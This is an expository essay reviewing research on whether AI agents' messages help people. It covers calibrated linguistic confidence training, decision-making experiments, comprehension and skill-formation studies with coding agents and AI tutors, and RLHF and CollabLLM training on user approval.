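Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 30% of patients are ill, someone who says "30%" about every patient is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the ill from the healthy. Someone who uses the 80% agent correctly is also calibrated, saying 63% for some patients and 10% for the rest. The second person has a better average logarithmic score, −0.45 compared with −0.61 for the first.

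### Training a model to give its readers calibrated beliefs

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of score into a training reward. They wanted to keep language models from stating false things fluently and with complete confidence. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Because the definition concerns the reader's beliefs, it also applies to long texts with many claims, for which a single confidence figure would not make sense.

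Band and colleagues would ideally have rewarded the model for how its readers' decisions turned out, but such outcomes are hard to collect and to trace back to a particular text. Forecasts are a reasonable substitute because an earlier mathematical result shows that people with fully calibrated forecasts can't do better by second-guessing them and can tell in advance how well they will do on average. Weaker forms of calibration give weaker guarantees. The form Band and colleagues measured covers decisions in which a person either commits to an answer or says she doesn't know.

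They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, as follows:

1. **Practice questions.** They took trivia questions with known answers. A larger language model turned each one into a request for a paragraph, such as a paragraph about the novel in which a boy hides in an apple barrel on a ship.
2. **Summary distillation.** For 10,000 requests, the untrained model wrote eight paragraphs each. The model Claude 2 merged each set of eight into one paragraph that expressed confidence according to how often a claim had appeared. If seven of the eight named *Treasure Island*, the summary might put it at about 90%. Llama then learned by supervised learning to write such summaries directly, so that one paragraph now showed how much its own attempts disagreed.
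3. **A surrogate reader.** Claude read paragraphs by the new model, listed the answers that each one suggested to the original question, and gave each answer a probability. Asking Claude every time would have made the next step slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate it. One extracts the possible answers and the other assigns the probabilities. Together they are a simulated listener.
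4. **Reinforcement learning.** On another 40,000 questions, Llama wrote a paragraph, the surrogate reader made a forecast from it, and the forecast determined the reward.

Apart from a constant, the reward was

log f(y) − λ × |1 − Σ f(y′)| − β × log(π(z) ÷ π₀(z)).

Here f(y) is the probability that the surrogate reader assigned to the correct answer y, and the sum runs over all the answers it extracted. The last term compares the probability of the paragraph z under π, the model in training, with its probability under π₀, the model from step 2.

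The first term is the logarithmic score, which is the natural log of the probability a reader gives the right answer. One trained paragraph gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. The right answer was *Treasure Island*, so a reader who believes these figures scores ln 0.75 = −0.29. If it had been *Tom Sawyer*, the score would have been −3.0. When the right answer got no probability, training counted it as 0.0001, for a score of −9.2. An uncertain model therefore does better to mention the alternatives than to put all the probability on one answer.

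The second term is needed because the surrogate reader estimates each probability separately, so the probabilities may not add up to 1. A paragraph that led it to give 100% to each of two rival answers would get a perfect logarithmic score if either was right. Band and colleagues set λ to 5, which lowers the score by 5 points in this case. They prove that with any λ above 1, the true probabilities are again the only best forecast.

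The third term, with β set to 0.1, penalises the model for writing paragraphs it would have been unlikely to write before this stage. Lazaridou and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep their speakers close to human language. In both cases, the text might otherwise work only on the listener used in training.

### What the human readers did

Band and colleagues tested the paragraphs on paid annotators, using 1,008 trivia questions and one paragraph per question from each of three models. The comparison model was rewarded only for correct answers. To measure calibration error, they grouped forecasts by confidence, took the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of forecasts that were right, and averaged the gaps.

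| How the model learned | Readers' top answer correct | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Summary distillation | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Summary distillation, then logarithmic-score reward | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The differences in accuracy are within sampling error. The first model's readers had no reason to doubt anything, so they were almost certain every time, but they were wrong in four cases out of ten. The third model's readers picked the right answer about as often and had a much better idea of when to trust their choice.

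This is good evidence that a model can learn to express its uncertainty in words so that a careful reader can recover it, but weaker evidence that those words help people. Band and colleagues told the annotators to ignore what they knew about the answer and interpret the paragraphs literally, because the researchers were interested in users who rely heavily on the model. A reader who remembers *Treasure Island* from school may instead give the 15% for *The Wizard of Oz* no weight, or may begin to doubt what she knew. The annotators also had the correct answer in front of them. They recorded how confident the paragraph would make a reader and whether the answer it favoured was right. They made no decisions with anything at stake, and there was no comparison group without a paragraph. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the test comes closer to measuring what the text itself conveys than its behavioural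 value.

Of 117 candidate annotators, 15 passed two qualifying rounds, and the researchers later removed five whose answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's. The remaining annotators therefore read somewhat as Claude does, which makes them a poor check on whether model readers match people in general. Many of the confidence statements were plain percentages, and Band and colleagues left open how people would interpret vaguer ones such as "I am fairly sure".

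With Claude as the reader, the benefit carried over to unfamiliar material, but the reader's confidence became less reliable. The calibration error was 0.108 on trivia, 0.213 on school and college science questions, and 0.342 on biomedical questions written by experts, compared with 0.620 on the biomedical set for the model that had learned only from correct answers. When the trained model wrote short biographies, a larger share of its claims was true than of the comparison model's. Band and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to make less precise claims. Vague claims can raise a score that counts true statements. A reward for forecasts on specific questions discourages this vagueness, but only for the questions asked.

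The work used an earlier generation of models. Even in 2024, GPT-4 did about as well without such training. Given eight examples of summaries with stated confidence, it reached a calibration error of 0.119 on trivia and an accuracy of 80%, against 65% for the trained Llama. The idea of rewarding a text for the accuracy of the beliefs a reader takes from it has lasted better.

### How much of the value people capture

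Experiments in which people do make decisions are less encouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with an AI system do worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. AI advice can still help in such cases, though the result gets quoted as proof that it doesn't. If a person scores 60 alone, the AI 80 and the pair 70, the advice has raised the person's score by 10 even though the pair did worse than the AI. The finding is relevant to whether the AI should decide by itself, but judging whether its messages helped requires comparing people's decisions with and without them. According to Guo, Ustun and Hullman, the meta-analysis also found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

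People often fail to use much of the valuable information available to them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the judgments of 5,524 people who had watched videos and estimated whether each was genuine or fake. The benchmark was the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from everything on record about the videos, including the judgments of the people and the AI. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of this value, and people's unaided judgments about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their judgments contained about 30%, so they would have done better to copy the predictions.

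The same group tested whether people gain more from an AI that uses information they lack. In a preregistered experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then after seeing an estimate from one of two nearly equally accurate AI models. One model used only four features that participants could understand, such as the year the house was built. The other also used the year of remodelling and a quality rating, which the researchers labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants could learn little from them. The researchers added noise to this second model's data to keep it from being more accurate. They calculated that its estimates could reduce the error in people's own guesses by at most 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the first model.

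The better-informed model's advantage in practice was small. Its estimates reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model's, and the 95% intervals overlapped. How the AI presented its estimate made more difference. One group saw only the estimate, a second also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it, and a third saw all of this with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people's own guesses had lacked. With the better-informed model, the reductions in error were 5.96, 5.88 and 6.94 points respectively, so listing the features had no measurable effect and highlighting them reduced error by about another point.

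With the other model, the group that saw highlights improved by only 5.31 points. If the groups were of similar size, the remaining participants with that model must have improved by about 6.3 points, slightly more than the 5.9 for those who had the better-informed model but saw no highlights. The better-informed AI's small overall advantage therefore seems to have come entirely from the people who saw highlights, which showed them where the extra information was. The researchers deliberately built the knowledge gap into the task and present the experiment as a proof of concept, so the size of the effect where such gaps arise naturally is still unknown.

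Guo, Ustun and Hullman used people's unaided decisions to interpret two older experiments with conflicting results. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They did poorly on their own, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The analysis found that nearly all the explanations of product reviews offered almost no information that people's own judgments had missed, which may explain the difference. A pilot without explanations could have revealed this lack of new information beforehand.

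In the hotel study, one explanation highlighted ten words chosen at random, and accuracy in that group still rose by 7 points, with an interval that overlaps those for the real explanations. Much of the gain probably had little to do with which words the explanation highlighted.

In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the people who used language models had worse beliefs than the control group about what the condition might be, but made about equally good decisions about where to seek care. The biopsy problem shows how this can happen, since a belief can be quite wrong and still fall on the right side of the threshold for action. If we scored only the decisions, the two groups would look about the same. But the worse beliefs could still harm a patient later, for example when she has to describe her problem to a doctor.

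### When advice changes what people go on to find out

The calculations so far assume that the reader acts on a message without investigating further, but in practice a physician can order more tests and the shop owner can open another log. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model people who receive advice before doing this further research. These people reason perfectly, know how reliable the advice is, and decide how much more to find out by weighing the expected benefit against the time and effort required. Chen and colleagues then ask whether the final decision improves, without counting that time and effort.

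If there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy, advice provably cannot make decisions worse on average, whatever the actions and stakes. This holds for a broad class of research costs, but the guarantee fails with three states.

In their example, 30% of patients have a mild illness, 60% have a condition that makes treatment dangerous, and 10% are severely ill. Treatment is worth 1 for the first group, −3 for the second and 3 for the third, and no treatment is worth 0. Without advice, the physician does best to run tests. Her decisions are then worth 0.364 per patient, and the tests take effort equivalent to 0.244.

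Now an AI system tells her, without error, whether each patient is severely ill. She treats those who are. Among the others, one in three has the mild illness, and treatment would harm the other two. More tests could tell them apart, but the possible benefit no longer justifies the effort, so she treats none of them. Her decisions are worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, which is 17.6% less than before. Her patients are worse off on average, even though the advice was always true and she responded to it rationally.

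She is better off, since she now gets 0.300 with no effort instead of 0.364 minus 0.244 for effort. Whether the advice did harm therefore depends on who does the research and who bears the result. The shop owner may have made a good trade if she saves an hour of reading logs and accepts a slightly higher risk to her own shop, but a physician who saves that hour passes the risk to patients.

The no-message baseline has to include the research that people would have done for themselves. Ordinary calculations of the value of information would leave it out, which can make harmful advice look useful. A physician with neither advice nor tests does best to treat nobody, which scores 0. The advice is worth 0.300 compared with that score, but −0.064 compared with what she would really have done without it.

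More accurate advice doesn't always improve decisions. Chen and colleagues show that wherever advice can be harmful, there is a way to make it steadily more informative, starting from no advice, so that decisions first get worse and only later improve. They also give cases where making advice easier to interpret makes decisions worse, because people who absorb it more easily stop looking sooner.

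These results are theoretical, with no data from people, and don't show how often such harm occurs. In another example, the loss is under 1%. But the conditions are easy to meet. The shop owner has at least three possible causes to consider: the update, the payment company, and the setting she changed by hand. If a report correctly rules out the payment company, she could undo the update without checking the setting.

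Experiments can detect this effect only if they let people look further. Bean and colleagues let their control group search wherever they usually would. Band and colleagues' surrogate reader makes its forecast directly from the paragraph, so their reward does not reflect what a person would have gone on to check.

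## The view that messages help when people come away understanding more

On this view, a message helps if the person who receives it understands more afterwards, either about the work the agent has done or about how to do such work themselves. Without that understanding, a shop owner who has chosen well, and with the right degree of confidence, may still not know what to do when the next fault occurs.

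Understanding an agent's work matters most to people who have to answer for it, because they may need to correct the agent or take over from it. A good result that they can't explain is little help with either.

Someone who prefers to score decisions can reply that understanding matters only because it improves later decisions, so researchers should score those too. That seems right in principle, but researchers would have to know in advance which decisions to score, and understanding is most useful for problems that nobody foresaw.

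### Michie's demand on learning systems

The idea is older than language models. In the 1980s the British AI researcher Donald Michie divided machine-learning systems into three classes, summarised in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024). A weak system gets better at its task as it receives data. A strong system also communicates what it has learned in a form people can understand. An ultra-strong system does both and also teaches its user to perform better.

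Researchers can test the requirement that the user perform better by having her do the task before and after the lesson. If she finds an explanation perfectly clear but can't use it, the system is strong but not ultra-strong.

Mestha and colleagues tried to detect this kind of learning from the conversation itself. In one of their experiments, a chemist and a language model exchanged proposals for synthesising a drug molecule, each with an explanation. Every message had a tag showing whether its sender accepted the other's proposal, disputed it, rejected it or revised their own. A session counted as ultra-strong for one party if that party only accepted or revised, and revised at least once. Two chemists each had 20 sessions with the model. The model met this standard in 8 sessions with one chemist and 11 with the other, and neither chemist ever met it. The tags are at best a rough guide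 to learning, since a person can also revise a right answer into a wrong one.

### Five ways to measure understanding

The easiest way to find out whether the shop owner understood the report is to ask her, and people can judge their own understanding to some extent. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students rated how well they understood their code before they saw any questions about it, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores. But people can't report a gap they don't know about, so self-reports are probably least reliable when a message has left something out.

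A comprehension test consists of questions with known answers about what the agent did, said or produced. It identifies people who feel that they understand but don't. But the result depends heavily on the choice of questions, and some questions mainly test memory.

Researchers can instead ask people to explain the work in their own words and score the explanation by a rubric, a written list of what each score requires. This avoids the hints that multiple-choice questions can give. But it underrates people who understand the work but explain it badly, and a careless grader may give credit for a fluent account of how such things usually work.

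Another test is to have people predict what the system will do. Researchers on explainable AI call this simulatability, and it was a popular measure before chatbots. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had people estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. People predicted the model's output better when it used few features and they could see how it worked. But seeing how it worked made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits for prediction in only a few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not show which ones had helped. People can also predict a system without knowing when to trust it. The shop owner might learn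 that her agent always blames the latest update, and so predict its answers perfectly, without knowing whether they are right.

In an unaided test, the person does a new task without the agent. This test comes closest to what Michie asked for, but its results also depend on the person's initial skill and the quality of the work the agent left behind. Most researchers give the test within minutes of the lesson, so they learn little about what people retain.

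### The coding-agent experiment

Balepur and colleagues combined several of these measures. Their 54 students had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with a 5 × 5 board and two symbols per turn. Half used the agent, which summarised its edits and let students accept or reject them. The other half used the chatbot, which couldn't see their code, so they had to write the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

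Nobody told the students that questions would follow. A language model then wrote 12 questions about each student's own code, and the students answered them without looking at it, apart from any snippet that a question displayed. The average scores were:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
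| What is this snippet of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users scored about 17 points lower across the four types of question. More than half of that gap comes from recognising their own snippets, where they scored little above the 50% expected from guessing. People who type code remember what it looks like, and it is debatable how much a supervisor needs that. Without this type of question, the gap shrinks to 11 points. The result on the purpose question is harder to explain away, because the students could see the snippet and still often couldn't say what it did for their game. The groups were level on questions about the effects of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that the agent users understood how the site behaved without knowing its code.

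How well a game worked barely predicted how well its maker understood it. Students' background knowledge and the tool they used explained 40% of the variation in comprehension, and adding the game's accuracy raised that to 42%. Students who knew more web programming built better games when they used a chatbot but not when they used an agent, so a teacher who graded only the agent users' games could not have told which of them knew the subject.

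All the students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using the chatbot. The researchers estimate that starting from better code raised the former agent users' scores by about 18 points out of 100, but that their poorer comprehension lowered them by about 20. Overall, they scored 4 points higher than the other students, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. That interval is too wide to conclude that the groups were equally good at extending their code. The separate estimates for code and comprehension are also less reliable than the overall comparison, because the researchers did not randomly assign how well students understood their code.

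The experiment can't show whether the agent's messages helped, because it had no group whose agent edited code without summaries. The summaries clearly didn't make up for not having written the code. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on comprehension, about the same as the 65% for students who pasted the task's requirements into the prompt. Students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. However, the students who accepted changes file by file also knew more beforehand, and these groups are small and overlap.

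The model is also old now, and all the participants were students making one small game. Someone who expects to maintain a program for years might read an agent's summaries more carefully than a student who expects to hand it in. The main limitation is that the two tools differed both in who wrote the code and in what the AI told the student. The experiment is therefore better evidence that writing code helps people understand it than that the agent's messages caused the students to understand less. The students still preferred the agent, even though they understood their code less well when they used it.

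### What people can explain afterwards

Professionals, too, can get a working result without understanding it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use a coding agent on an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The developers had up to two hours and 15 minutes to add a series of features, which the researchers checked with 136 automated tests. The developers then explained how they had approached each task, for up to 3 points, and how their solution worked, for up to 4, so the first two tasks were worth up to 14 points in total. Three language models graded the explanations and compared each account of the solution with the developer's code, so a plausible description of how such features usually work earned little if the developer's version worked differently.

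Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group for both test results and explanations. One of the other two passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding. "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files," this developer said. They had asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5% of prompts and had rarely reviewed its output. The other developer passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

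Ten people are too few to show how common such cases are, and Qiao and colleagues don't claim otherwise. An explanation also shows only what a person says when asked. The developer who had read none of the files might have worked out the solution in fifteen minutes if something had broken.

A spreadsheet experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of what the agent tells people, because it compared two versions of the same agent. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an agent called PISTA that pauses after each important step to explain what it did and why, and to show the formula and cells involved. The user can then ask questions, correct the step or try an alternative. The plain version makes all its changes at once and then sends a summary. Sixteen people each used both versions, on different tasks, and afterwards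 explained aloud what the agent had done.

The researchers counted the parts of each explanation that described a step, gave a reason, named a formula, pointed out an error or cited a specific cell or value. People gave an average of 4.38 of these after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the plain version. They completed about the same share of the work, 53% with PISTA and 50% with the plain version. If the explanations reflect understanding, a researcher who compared only the finished spreadsheets would have missed the main benefit.

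That condition is doubtful, because the count rises with detail and PISTA had just shown people the details. A participant could repeat a formula's name without knowing why the agent had used it. PISTA's users could also intervene at every step, and Sabouri and colleagues themselves credit taking part in the work more than reading about it. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which is a drawback if the trust is undeserved.

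### Teaching novices what experts do

In those experiments, the agent explained its own work. A model can also try to teach people a skill it has found in other people's behaviour, which is closer to what Michie had in mind. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a child had made a mistake in maths, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

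People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then read these steps and replied to five new mistakes. Others read a three-step framework that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors, or got no guidance. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. On average, the experts' replies scored 0.84 points higher than the unguided novices' and 0.43 higher than those of novices who had read the interview framework. Novices who had read the model's steps scored 0.09 higher than the experts, well within the margin of error.

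Most of the advantage over the interview framework was in caring. The model had detected that experts acknowledge a child's effort and offer encouragement, and its instructions for novices included this in two separate steps, whereas the framework only listed encouragement among many options. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

This system nominally qualifies as ultra-strong because it found a pattern in data and people performed better after reading about it. But a novice can follow an instruction to praise the child's effort without knowing why it helps or when it would sound false. People can perform better right after a lesson just by following a rule, so a good unaided test also includes cases that the rule doesn't fit. The model that wrote the steps also did the main scoring, and nobody checked whether children learned more from the replies.

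### Learning a skill with an AI at hand

Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's own code from learning to program, which carries over to other code. Several randomised trials have measured this kind of learning by letting people use an AI while they learn and then testing them without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior developers learn the programming library Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz taken afterwards without it, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The Decoder notes that the developers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them learn its main ideas. An assistant that prevents errors may therefore also reduce how much people learn.

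The results for school mathematics are similar. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised with or without GPT-4. Students who had GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those who didn't, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In their experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Their first essays were also better, though the AI's writing could account for part of that. They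 also got higher grades on a second essay a week later, which is better evidence that they had learned something because everyone wrote it without AI.

These trials differ in subject and test, so the conflict may have no single explanation, but what people asked the AI for is a likely factor. In the programming trial, developers who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). Contractor and Reyes found that most of their students used ChatGPT to explain things. The few who mainly had it do the writing no longer had an advantage in their essays a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

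In all three cases people chose how to use the AI. Those who ask conceptual questions may be keener or more able, and might have done better with any tool. The mathematics trial avoids this problem because it also assigned some students to a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. These students did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI, so changing what the AI told students removed the harm but didn't improve on ordinary practice.

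### Tutors that people don't have to outsmart

A tutor's messages are meant to teach, so AI systems set up as tutors should get better results, and recent trials mostly show that they do.

In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, took a test, had an hour-long lesson and then took a second test with different questions. The tutors knew what each student had got wrong on the first test but never saw the second. Students gained about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The difference fell within the limit the researchers had set for treating the gains as similar, a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction.

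In English secondary schools, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform with students' usual science revision. Afterwards, students with the platform scored an average of 13.95 marks, and the others scored 11.39. But 31% of those who took the first test never took the second, and more of these students came from the group without the platform. The remaining students in the two groups may therefore have differed in ability or motivation, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

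Matching an hour with a human tutor is much harder than beating ordinary revision. Shen and Tamkin's developers without AI were also a demanding comparison, because they were practising the skill that the quiz tested.

### What people can safely leave to an agent

One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked why you would learn all this when an AI could build it for you. The question is fair, because people hire accountants and mechanics so that they don't have to understand tax law or gearboxes, and reading an explanation takes time they could spend on something they care about more.

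The objection holds when the person can easily see whether the result is right and a mistake would be easy to undo. If the shop owner has an agent crop her product photographs, she can check the cropped versions and keep the originals. She gains nothing from knowing which software it used. Sabouri and colleagues accept that agents may be able to work alone when tasks are simple and errors are easy to spot. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that someone building a website for fun may not need to understand its code.

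The argument that a good result is enough is much weaker when a bad result looks like a good one until later, as with the repaired website that could still crash after a password change. It fails when someone has to approve a step that can't be reversed, or will have to take over the work. It also fails for a student, whose goal is to learn rather than to finish the exercise.

We can rely on accountants without understanding their work partly because other people do understand it, and examine them, audit them or hold them liable. Agents need people who can do the same, though a company might reasonably leave this to a few engineers rather than every user. Anthropic says it studies how AI affects programmers' skills partly because people will still need to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. If those engineers learned their trade by accepting an agent's edits, they may not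 be able to do this.

Even someone who needs to understand an agent's work rarely needs to understand all of it. Before the shop owner undoes the update, she should know that she will lose her changes, how to get them back, and what she would see if the diagnosis were wrong. She doesn't need to recognise which of two equivalent snippets is in her checkout page. A good comprehension test would base its questions on what the person will have to do later. By that standard, the question about what would happen if the code changed, on which the two groups of students scored the same, deserves at least as much weight as the question with the largest gap between them.

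### Training for understanding

Few developers seem to have trained a model to improve people's understanding. One exception is LearnLM, which Google made by training an existing model further for teaching. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested it with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Human tutors supervised the model and could revise its messages before students saw them. Students tutored by LearnLM under this supervision solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone.

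That is encouraging, but the trial had no group taught by the same model without the special training, so it's unclear how much the training added. With fairly little guidance, the tutors in *StudentBench* did as well as people, which suggests that a capable general model may need only suitable instructions.

The most direct method would be to reward a model for how much its student improves on an unaided test, but this would be slow. Band and colleagues used 40,000 questions to train their model on forecasts, which was feasible because a simulated reader made the forecasts. With real students and one-hour lessons, the same number of rewards would take 40,000 hours of students' time. Each reward would also be noisy, because a student's score depends partly on luck and how well she slept. The developers would also have to hide the test from the model, or it could learn to coach students on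 the questions. *StudentBench* already takes this precaution when evaluating tutors, and also forbids them to speculate about what the second test contains.

For coding agents, there are mostly just proposals so far. Balepur and colleagues suggest training them for understanding as well as task completion. For example, when people paste in their instructions, the agent could ask them to review the code before it continues. They also suggest rewarding readable code, because students whose main file was shorter and had fewer comments understood it better. This is only a correlation among 27 people, and a reward for short files could teach an agent to leave out error-handling code. It would be safer to test each change on people first, with questions about their own programs and a later task they do alone.

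## The view that the people who receive messages are the best judges of them

In every measure discussed so far, someone other than the shop owner decides what counts as help. An experimenter marks the target, a researcher sets the payoffs, or an examiner writes the questions. It would be simpler to ask the owner. On this view, a message helps if the person who received it judges that it did, so developers should measure and train for approval, which is that person's rating of a message or preference for it over another.

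Only the recipient knows whether she is trying to save the day's sales or to learn how her site works, and how much she can stand to read while customers are leaving. A researcher who tests her comprehension assumes that she ought to want to understand. Even a researcher using decision theory has to ask her how bad it would be to lose her changes.

Many requests also have no correct answer to check a response against. If she asks the agent to draft an apology to her customers, she can't use server logs to judge which of two drafts is better, but she can say which one she would rather send.

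Outsiders may be poor substitutes for the people who receive messages. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examines assistants that guide people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. Outside annotators' ratings of the conversations agreed well with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users' own ratings (0.24). The annotators may have missed what the users cared about, though careless rating by the users would also lower their agreement with the annotators.

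Ratings are cheap, too, and users of some websites compare replies for nothing.

Finally, overruling people on what helps them is somewhat paternalistic. Suppose the owner says that a short report was what she needed, and a researcher answers that a longer one would have raised her test score. She might reasonably reply that doing well on a test was not her goal. Her reply is strongest when she knows what she is giving up, like the students who preferred the coding agent even though they knew they understood their code less well with it.

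### From comparisons to a reward

Developers turn approval into training by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually has three steps:

1. **Paired comparisons.** People see two replies to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Comparisons avoid the problem that one person's 7 out of 10 is another person's 5.
2. **The reward model.** A second model learns to give each reply a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual formula comes from work on paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

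   P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

   Training minimises −log P for the choices people really made. Suppose the model gives report A a score of 1.0 and report B a score of 1.5. It then predicts that people will prefer A 38% of the time. If the owner picks A, the loss is −ln 0.38 = 0.97, and training raises A's score relative to B's. With A a full point ahead, the prediction would be 73% and the loss only 0.31.
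3. **Optimisation.** The language model learns to write messages that maximise the average of

   r(message) − β × log(π(message) ÷ π₀(message)),

   where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this step, and the second term is the penalty for drift that Band and colleagues used.

For the last step, many developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, which changes the language model a little at a time. Another algorithm, DPO, adjusts the language model directly on the pairs to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. It doesn't need a separate reward model.

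The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If recipients compare reports only with each other, the reward model's scores can show that people prefer report A to report B, but not whether either is better than no report.

The reward model also usually pools the choices of many people. Suppose 60% of them prefer a brief report and 40% a detailed one, and the language model starts out equally likely to write either. The reward model learns to score the brief report higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405. The language model that maximises the expression above multiplies the starting odds of a brief report by e^(0.405 ÷ β). With β at 0.1, those odds become about 58 to 1, so the model writes the brief report 98% of the time, and the people who prefer a detailed one almost never get it. The owner knows her own purposes, which is a good reason to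 ask her but a weaker reason to train her agent on what most strangers preferred.

### CollabLLM: rating a reply by the conversation it leads to

People who rate one reply at a time may undervalue questions. If the owner writes "payments are broken, please fix it," an immediate, confident answer looks more helpful than "did you change any settings by hand?" The question might save her an hour, but a person comparing the two replies doesn't see the time saved.

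Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, therefore scored each reply by simulating the conversation that might follow it. They point out that people often begin with only a rough idea of what they need, so an assistant has to help them work it out. Their procedure goes like this:

1. The assistant proposes a reply at some point in a conversation.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and continues the conversation with the assistant. It has a goal, such as an article that the user would be happy with, and instructions to be vague at first, save itself effort and make occasional mistakes.
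3. After up to two further turns, a program scores the whole conversation.
4. The program averages the scores of three such continuations, and this average is the reward for the reply.

The score for a conversation has three parts:

S(final product, reference solution) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J.

S measures whether the product is right, for example whether the code passes its tests or how closely a document matches the goal article. The middle term penalizes length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The penalty never exceeds 1. Wu, Galley and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so the penalty for 1,500 tokens is 0.15 or 0.75. J is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how engaging the assistant was.

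They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained one version to imitate the highest-scoring replies, then trained it further with PPO. They trained another with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies, first from stored conversations and then from new ones.

One simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote it at once and, without asking, made it convert the text to lower case and remove common words. The trained model first asked what the user wanted. A language model that judged helpfulness one reply at a time rated the immediate answer higher, but the reward based on simulated continuations was clearly higher for the questions. With simulated users, the original model solved 11.0% of difficult mathematics problems, or 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. The version trained with DPO on new conversations solved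 16.5%.

The reward combines correctness, brevity and a model's rating. No person rated anything during training, so it would be a stretch to call this training on approval. Wu, Galley and colleagues measured people's approval only later, when they tested the result. The simulated user is also told what the finished article should look like, which real users often don't know.

The researchers recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person had at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants: the original model, that model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 every three exchanges, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction on the same scale.

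CollabLLM got the highest of these ratings. According to the paper's summary, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher, and 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. One person who used the original model complained that "the AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

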